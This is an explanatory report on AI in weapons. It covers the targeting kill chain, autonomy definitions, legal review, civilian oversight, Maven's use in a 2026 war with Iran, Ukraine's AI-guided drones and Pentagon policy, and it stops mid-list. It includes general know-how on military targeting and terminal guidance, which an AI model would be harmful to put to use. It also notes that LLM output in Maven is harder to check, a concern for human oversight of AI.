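# AI in weapons: civilian oversight, ethics boards and human control

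## What AI weapons are and who supervises their use

"AI weapons" is a loose name for two kinds of military technology. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. Armed forces use both today. Governments, officers, campaigners and companies disagree about who should set limits on these systems and who could enforce those limits.

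Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI, and many don't use it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, includes mines and the rapid-fire guns that protect warships from missiles in this category in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC reports that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, in places without civilians, and that an operator can nearly always intervene. It worries that armed forces are now relaxing these practices as they add AI to targeting and learn to use drone swarms.

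### One attack, step by step

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) sets out six steps for attacking a target that appears while aircraft are already in the air, such as a truck-mounted missile launcher driving out of cover. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and officers call the sequence the kill chain.

To find the launcher, a drone or satellite has to be pointing at the right stretch of road, so commanders decide beforehand what their sensors should look for. Software can scan the images far faster than an analyst and flag a shape that resembles a launcher. To fix it, staff confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. Software can combine radar, video and other data into a proposed identification. An error in the identification is dangerous because everyone in the later steps relies on it. Tracking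 means keeping the launcher in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff have to fix it again.

Staff make most of the judgments in the step called "target", which the Air Force notes can take the longest. They choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They then estimate the harm to nearby civilians, consult the list of places that no one may strike, check the strike against the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire), and obtain approval. AI can do much of the preparation. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, describes systems that recommend targets or courses of action, and others that help to estimate civilian harm.

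In the engage step, an officer confirms that the launcher is hostile and orders the weapon's operator to fire. In the assess step, staff look at new images, which software can compare with earlier ones, and decide whether to strike again.

All this may have to happen within minutes, and the steps can run together. When an armed drone's own cameras detect the launcher, the crew can find and fix it almost at once, and may fire without a long approval process. An autonomous weapon shortens the sequence further. A person launches it, and its sensors and software then find, fix, track and fire on the target. The checks from the "target" step have to come before launch, when nobody yet knows exactly what the weapon will hit.

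Planning for many attacks also begins long before a weapon is launched. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe a cycle in which staff set goals, draw up target lists, choose the means of attack, carry out the mission and then assess it. Autonomous weapons operate only during the mission, but decision-support systems can shape the target list days earlier. A pilot may aim and fire by hand at a building that a program put on the list.

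### Advice and autonomy

If an autonomous weapon's software mistakes a bus for a launcher, the weapon attacks the bus, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person acts on it. Israel's Lavender, which classifies people, and the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes and US forces use, are decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the distinction can blur in use, since the person using the system may come to passively approve whatever it recommends.

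The line between AI weapons and other military AI can also blur in the stages before an attack. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, give the example of AI that analyses satellite images. One headquarters may use it for early warning of enemy movements, and another may use it to select targets. A rule that applies only to weapons would not cover much of what leads up to an attack.

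States took more than ten years to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, working mostly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The definition matters because any rules that states build on it will not cover weapons that fall outside it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to limit it to weapons that identify, select and engage targets, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. They feared that a definition without "identify" might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could narrow the talks too far. The text that the CCW's group of experts settled on has all three verbs. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, told a preparatory meeting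 for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that its members had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

People in the field also sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing.

- **In the loop**, a person must approve each attack. Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area with a warhead and then dive on a target, are the usual example. Most of their makers say that an operator watches over a two-way data link and must authorise the release of force, as researchers report on the ICRC's blog in *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023).
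- **On the loop**, a person watches and can stop the weapon. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, because the crew would have no time to approve each burst. An operator can still break off the engagement.
- **Out of the loop**, no person can intervene in time. A buried land mine explodes when a foot or a wheel sets it off, whoever that turns out to be.

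These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Human Rights Watch lists several loitering munitions, including Israel's Harpy and Russia's Lancet, as autonomous weapons, although most makers of such drones say a human is in the loop. The right label may depend on a software setting or on whether the data link survives jamming, so inspecting the airframe cannot settle it. Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee much control by itself. Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which means that people understand and can direct a use of force as well as formally approve it. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not require a person to approve each attack.

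### The rules of war and the legal review

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Its most relevant rules here are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at the military targets. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing means of attack that limit harm to civilians.

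The ICRC holds that software may carry out technical tasks, but the people who use it must apply these rules, judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgment. This is hard even when an officer has one launcher on a screen. With an autonomous weapon, the ICRC argues, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and must allow for changes that he or she can reasonably foresee. A commander might manage this in an empty stretch of sea, but in a town, where a fighter may surrender or a family may walk into the street after launch, there are soon too many possible outcomes to judge. The ICRC therefore wants tight limits on targets, places and duration. Russia's delegate disagreed at the United Nations meeting, saying that autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm and that he had heard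 no convincing argument for new restrictions.

Lawyers are supposed to review a weapon well before anyone fires it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewers ask whether a treaty already bans weapons of that type, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target, and whether they can limit its effects. Each state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

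*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that a machine-learning model can change after its legal review, so one check before deployment is no longer enough. The paper also argues that a new use should trigger a fresh review, as when operators began using Maven, originally a tool for analysing video, for targeting. Approving a weapon under Article 36 does not approve any particular attack with it. The paper concedes that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems could in principle pass such a review, and objects instead to how the army used them, particularly the number of targets they produced.

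### Civilian oversight and ethics boards

Officers and government lawyers carry out nearly all the checks described so far. Civilian oversight and ethics boards bring in other people with very different powers.

Civilian oversight is supervision of the armed forces by legislatures, civilian officials and courts whose decisions legally bind them. Voters choose the legislators. In the United States the president nominates the defence secretary and federal judges, and the Senate confirms them; in Britain the prime minister picks the defence secretary from Parliament. Their access to information varies considerably. A minister can call for almost any file. A legislative committee can summon witnesses and may receive secret briefings, but it relies heavily on what the ministry hands over. A judge sees the evidence the parties present.

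The civilians who supervise AI weapons also differ in what they can stop. A president or defence minister can halt a single strike, and the US Air Force notes that authority over certain sensitive targets may rest with someone above the joint force commander. Legislators act more slowly and on a larger scale. They can ban a weapon by law, refuse to fund it, block an appointment, or require the ministry to report on what it is doing. A court can order the government to stop an unlawful practice, but only after someone has brought a case that the judges agree to hear, which is almost always too late to stop an attack that lasts minutes.

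A defence minister is a civilian who gives orders to the armed forces, while a legislature or a court stands outside the chain of command. A minister who approves an AI weapon therefore provides civilian control of the military, but no outside check on the minister. The British campaign group UNA-UK records an attempt to use Parliament as such a check. In November 2021 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review what AI in weapons means for British forces. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, tabled the amendment.

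An ethics board judges whether a technology or its use is morally acceptable. The ministry or company that wants the advice normally appoints the members, who may be philosophers, lawyers, engineers or retired officers. It also decides what to show them, which may be little if the programme is secret. Members can make recommendations, publish if their terms allow it, and resign, but they usually cannot block the technology or its use. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed five principles for military AI in October 2019, but these became policy only when the defence secretary adopted them the following February. Someone with authority can give a board a veto, as the law does for the committees that approve medical experiments on people, but military ethics boards seldom have one.

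People disagree about who should set and enforce limits on AI weapons. Some would leave this to commanders, who are already responsible for their attacks under the law of armed conflict and are guided by military lawyers and internal policy. Others want legislators, civilian officials and judges to decide, because they can bind the armed forces by law and are directly or indirectly accountable to the public. Supporters of ethics boards want people with moral and technical training to examine a weapon before investment and habit make it hard to reject. Some AI companies set their own limits by forbidding certain uses in their contracts or preventing them in the product, although Assaad and Dorsey note that Meta and Google have both dropped commitments to keep their AI out of weapons. The ICRC, many campaigners and a large number of governments want a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls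 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to spend two years drafting a text but did not decide whether it will be binding.

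## How armed forces are building AI into weapons

Most of the AI that armed forces use in combat either helps headquarters staff choose targets or steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. US forces rely on the Maven Smart System to help choose targets, most prominently in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Ukraine widely uses self-steering attack drones, largely because Russian jamming kept cutting its pilots off from their aircraft. Armed forces and manufacturers supply most of the figures on both technologies, and they often use "autonomous" loosely.

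### Decision support: the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more video than its people could watch. Some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock, and nobody ever looked at the footage. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and now makes the Maven Smart System, the program officers see on their screens.

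Maven first combines data from different sources on one map. Radar signals, satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications arrive in different formats, and analysts used to collect them from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a version that drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the project, has said that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

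Computer-vision models then search the images for objects. The models are trained on labelled examples and score how closely a new shape resembles those examples. If the score is above a set cut-off, Maven draws a yellow box around the shape and labels it, and an analyst can confirm or reject the label. A lower cut-off will catch more missile launchers but also mislabel more buses as launchers.

Commanders can then list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, and sort them by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). When a user selects a target, the program proposes aircraft or units that could strike it and compares their distance, fuel and time to arrive. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March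 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

In exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures productivity, and a small team can also produce wrong targets quickly. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but gives no error rates to support this.

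Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, including the Joint Staff, the regional commands and NATO allies. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 in 2026, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. Until 2026 this was Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask Maven questions in ordinary language, as Dawn's *AI at war* notes, and have the model work through documents they upload. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also process thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency told her that these models made targeting five times faster, on top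 of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Language models may also make Maven's output harder to check. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it. If a model instead writes a paragraph about what the enemy intends, based on thousands of detections, the analyst would have to review many of those detections to check it, which would use up the time the model saved.

Claude is being phased out of Maven because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on its use. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of these models, if any, would run in Maven.

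### Maven in the war with Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Klare, these included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, also treats the scale and pace of the US and Israeli strikes as what was new, since several armed forces were already using AI in targeting.

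These totals count what the United States hit, but they do not show how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many proposals a person rejected, or how long anyone spent on each. An outsider would need those numbers to judge how much the human reviewers contributed. The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one, while *The New York Times* and other news organisations reported destroyed civilian buildings.

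Officers who used the tools praise their speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites a use outside targeting. Warnings about Iranian threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach an aircraft's cockpit, and according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command they now take two or three seconds.

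Claude's role in the war is less clear. The Washington Institute calls it an "additional reasoning layer" within Maven. Klare writes that the combined system can read damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes, but that does not show how much staff relied on the system for any particular strike.

Some advocates of Maven argue that it makes strikes more accurate and so spares civilians. The Iran campaign cannot yet settle this, partly because officials have blamed its most notorious error, a strike on a girls' school, on outdated maps rather than on new technology. There is some evidence from an older campaign in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose there after the United States introduced military AI, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This does not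 prove that Maven caused the rise, since the number and location of strikes may also have changed. But its advocates have not yet produced data showing that it protects civilians.

The pace of the strikes did not win the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reported that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In March, Defense One (2026) had carried a similar criticism that the military was putting tactics ahead of strategy. Maven can rank radar stations above missile depots if its users want that, but they still have to judge whether destroying either will help end the war.

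In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget, and moved it to the department's central AI office. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. It wants them to help connect the sensors and weapons of all the services and key allies in one network. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide this larger plan and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals.

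### Terminal guidance: Ukraine's drones

The typical Ukrainian attack drone is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. A pilot flies it by watching its video feed, so it depends on a radio link. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, came away disillusioned and wrote that the drones were "highly susceptible" to jamming. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) quotes him and argues that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem.

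Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without its radio link to the pilot. The pilot flies towards the target, places a marker on it and locks on. A small computer on the drone then looks for the same object in each new camera frame. If the object has drifted to the left of the picture, the computer turns the drone left until the object is back in the centre. It repeats this many times a second until impact. Radio jamming cannot stop the drone after lock-on because it no longer needs outside instructions. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera and describes the software as fairly simple.

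NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that The Fourth Law, one of Ukraine's main makers of AI drones, ran in a field outside Kyiv. The target was a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. The company says its computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds.

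A person is in the loop until the drone locks onto its target. If jamming cuts the link in the seconds that follow, the pilot can no longer see what the drone sees or call off the attack. Most governments' use of the term "autonomous weapon system" still excludes such a drone, because a person chose the target. It resembles a guided missile, which some governments wanted to keep out of the definition.

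The line is harder to draw when the drone can also recognise targets. The Fourth Law trained its software on hours of combat footage, and the drone's computer can pick out tanks, light armoured vehicles and flying objects. CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the distance at which Ukrainian drones can recognise equipment has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in ideal conditions. A pilot can use this recognition as a prompt and still choose the target, but the same ability would allow the drone to choose for itself. The public has only The Fourth Law's word for what its software can do and for who selects the targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company, told NPR that this kind of software can let a drone "choose a target autonomously", while the head of his test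 team insisted that humans select the targets.

Ukraine's long-range drones use AI for navigation too. Russian forces jam satellite signals or send false ones, so the drone's software matches roads, rivers and the shape of the land in its camera footage against satellite images stored on board. Near the target, the drone switches from manual to autonomous control and searches its live video for military equipment. This account comes from the Ukrainian defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

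### How many drones, and how often they hit

The hit rates people usually quote come from the CSIS study, which found that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. It also found that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two findings are fairly consistent, since a unit would need five to ten drones on average for one hit at a 10–20% hit rate, and fewer than two at 70–80%.

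However, CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, and did not run a controlled trial. A "hit" could also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting software his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. The software may have improved since, and the car in NPR's test was moving, but that test was a manufacturer's demonstration away from the front, which is much easier than an attack under fire.

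Ukraine's use of AI-guided drones has grown quickly, though the figures come from people with different vantage points. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Ukraine had published no target for 2025, but Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that she believed it wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it would buy that year, or about a million. Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range drones to 2025. In 2026 Ukraine extended it to larger fixed-wing drones, which began hitting Russian supply convoys that spring in a zone reaching roughly 150 miles behind the front.

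The most recent figures are for the American-made Hornet, one of these larger drones, which can fly more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, for the defence publisher Janes, that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. An unnamed defence source gave Janes these figures on 2 September 2026.

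The Hornet may be the nearest thing to an autonomous weapon system in mass use in Ukraine. Janes's reference guide describes an optical system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". If the drone does this without a person choosing the target, it fits the definition. But the phrase "AI guidance and targeting" does not make clear who chooses the target, and the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed the software itself. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones reach their targets on routes programmed in advance, and that operators still control some of those sent against the most valuable targets. Cruise missiles have followed programmed routes for decades, and this form of autonomy has little to do with choosing a target.

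Ukrainian usage adds to the confusion. CSIS notes that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its forces use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated all of the machines by remote control. CSIS concluded in 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to engage. Azhnyuk, a manufacturer, predicted to the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that a soldier will one day press a button in a phone app and the drone will find the target, attack it and assess the damage. The Hornet figures suggest, but do not prove, that part of this may already be happening.

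### Russia, Israel and China

Russia has also put AI into its attack drones, with mixed results. The Lancet-3, a loitering munition, had problems with its lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. A person had presumably approved the vehicle as a target, so the footage shows how an attack can go wrong after a sound human decision. Both sides had such problems and turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed.

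In May 2025, Ukrainian officials noticed more Russian drones with some AI capability. Frontliner's *Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Russia has partly integrated AI into the strike drones it sends against Ukrainian cities. The capabilities of the newer models are less certain. For example, Russian drone experts claim that the Tyuvik drone has an autopilot that steers by stored maps and image recognition.

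The Washington Institute notes that Israel has used Gospel, Lavender and other targeting programs for years. Similar tools are spreading in the Middle East with American help. US Central Command reportedly used a tool resembling Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against Houthi forces in Yemen, and it has announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

China has published far less about what its forces can do. RUSI includes it among the countries where AI has become integral to modernising targeting, along with Russia, Ukraine and Britain. Its government declared in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and it paraded uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing in September 2025. The parade could not show how much these vehicles do without a human operator. Ukrainian pilots, Russian footage and American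 officials have given outsiders some way to test claims about those countries' systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its systems have no comparable combat record.

### The American build-up

The Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, wants AI to become a normal part of how US forces fight. In a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months (Department of War, 2026).

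Three of the projects directly concern weapons and targeting. Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is to develop AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons within hours. The memorandum is evidence of what Hegseth wants, not evidence that these projects have produced fielded systems.

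His instructions on speed matter more for oversight. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for the repeated legal reviews that Assaad and Dorsey recommend for software that changes. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which may include safeguards that exist only in department policy. He also ordered that new AI contracts permit "any lawful use", the wording that Anthropic refused.

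In July 2026 Hegseth put one official in charge of acquiring uncrewed systems. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, he complained that adversaries together make millions of these systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. According to DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, the manager will report to Feinberg and oversee the development, purchase and fielding of uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air. Only Hegseth and Feinberg will have more authority over purchases. The manager will also take charge of a task force for countering enemy drones and of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on swarms. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* traces this group to Replicator, a Biden-era drone initiative.

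The Pentagon has asked for about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts. That is nearly 240 times the roughly $226 million the group previously received. All the drone and counter-drone requests total almost $74 billion. Congress decides how much the Pentagon gets.

Hegseth's largest proposal is a new command for autonomous warfare. In April 2026 he told a House committee that he would soon announce it as a "sub-unified" command, meaning one beneath an existing command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved a draft defence bill that would permit a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems under a four-star officer, DefenseScoop reported. A committee staffer told Defense One (2026) that Ukraine's separate drone service had partly inspired the idea. Another said the command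 would have special powers to test and evaluate new weapons, and limited powers to buy them.

On 30 September Hegseth adopted the larger version and proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, it would be the twelfth US combatant command, and each service would set up a component under it. For now it consists of a planning team under Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the team's timetable, dated 30 November. The team is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

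A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation in law, so Congress could attach conditions on testing, reporting or human control. If Congress does not act, West and his deputy wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress could still deny the command its full legal status and much of its money, but the Pentagon evidently expects to start building it either way.

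## The case for relying on commanders, military lawyers and internal policy

Many officers, military lawyers and defence officials believe that armed forces already have the rules and the people they need to control AI weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, whether or not software chooses the target. Commanders are accountable for the attacks they order, lawyers advise them, and a defence ministry can add stricter rules and revise them as the technology changes. Supporters of this view also argue that outsiders would know less than the officers they supervised and would slow them down while an opponent with fewer limits moved ahead.

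President Trump took much the same position in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) attributes public trust in the American armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the troops. It also accuses rivals of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

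### Existing law and the commanders who answer to it

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market, with no means of directing it at fighters, already breaks the rule of distinction. Prosecutors need no new treaty or statute to make that case. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore change the law only for attacks that are lawful now, such as a strike on a warship far from any civilian, so people who hold this view think a ban would only do harm.

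They are right about what the law forbids, but their argument also depends on someone enforcing the law, and attacks without AI give some reason to doubt that this will happen. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigators blamed human error and equipment failures. The military disciplined 16 people, but nobody faced criminal charges, because the investigators concluded that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. An officer whose autonomous weapon hit a hospital could also argue that senior officials had approved the weapon and that its software had picked the building. Officers still have strong reasons to be careful, since a mistake can end a career without a trial, but someone, usually a more senior officer, has to be willing to punish them.

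### Whether machines would discriminate better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave. In a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers are often frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has a better view, where a soldier might shoot first.

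Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that compares each proposed attack with coded rules, taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that breaks them. He claimed only that robots might one day behave better than people in narrow missions, and he supported a moratorium until somebody could show that they did.

Arkin was right to compare robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones, since real soldiers are the alternative. The governor's weakness is that it can enforce a rule against attacking civilians only if the software can tell who is a civilian. A tank has a distinctive shape, but a farmer with a rifle, a wounded fighter and a man trying to surrender differ from a lawful target mainly in what they are doing and why. AI has become far better at interpreting images since 2009 and may learn to make these distinctions well. But armed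 forces have not published tests that compare AI's errors with those of soldiers in the same conditions, and Airwars found no sign that military AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

Software also makes mistakes in a different pattern from soldiers. A soldier who panics makes one soldier's mistake, but a flaw in recognition software is present in every copy, and Ukraine was launching about 110 Hornets a day in the summer of 2026. Nobody can remove fear from every soldier, though, while engineers who find a software flaw can correct it in every copy.

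### A moral defence of taking people out of the loop

The philosopher Erich Riesen went further than Arkin in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), arguing that states may have a duty to build these weapons. His starting point resembles the principle Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones, that a state should not expose its soldiers to risks that serve no purpose. Drones protect their pilots from death, but the pilots still kill people, and some suffer for it afterwards. Autonomous weapons would also spare them that psychological and moral harm. Riesen added that armed forces with such weapons could use less lethal methods, because no soldier's life would depend on shooting first. He limited the argument to just wars and to weapons that reliably operate within the laws of war.

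The second limit is important because, without evidence that a weapon is reliable, Riesen's argument supports research but not deployment.

His point about moral harm is also hard to reconcile with the claim that commanders answer for every attack. If a commander is fully answerable for what the weapon does, she still carries the moral burden, and may carry more of it because she never saw the target. If she is not fully answerable, the accountability that is supposed to make outside oversight unnecessary is weaker. A defender could fairly reply that one burdened commander is better than twenty burdened pilots, but that means giving up part of the moral harm argument to keep the claim about accountability.

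The hope for less lethal war is the most speculative part of this case. Robots would make less lethal methods possible, but armed forces would still have to choose them, and the AI drones used in Ukraine carry explosives.

### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Paul Scharre (2023), now at the Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the first version. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers weapons from design to use, but not mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

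The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, one that can "select and engage targets" on its own after activation. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a type of target such as one model of tank.

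These definitions settle some cases that look doubtful in Ukraine. If a pilot locks a drone onto one truck and the drone flies the last 500 metres alone, it would count as semi-autonomous under the directive. If the pilot sent the same drone to find and hit any truck of that model within ten kilometres, it would be autonomous.

Both kinds of weapon need legal review and realistic testing. Autonomous weapons also need unanimous approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before operational use.

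| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Human judgment** | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow this |
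| **Limits on attacks** | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator; the plan for its use accounts for risks to non-targets | Staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| **Safety** | The design minimises the likelihood and consequences of failure | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, and trained operators can easily understand the controls and switch functions off |
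| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| **AI principles** | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Deployment and use will follow them |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

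Four categories of weapon skip the senior review:

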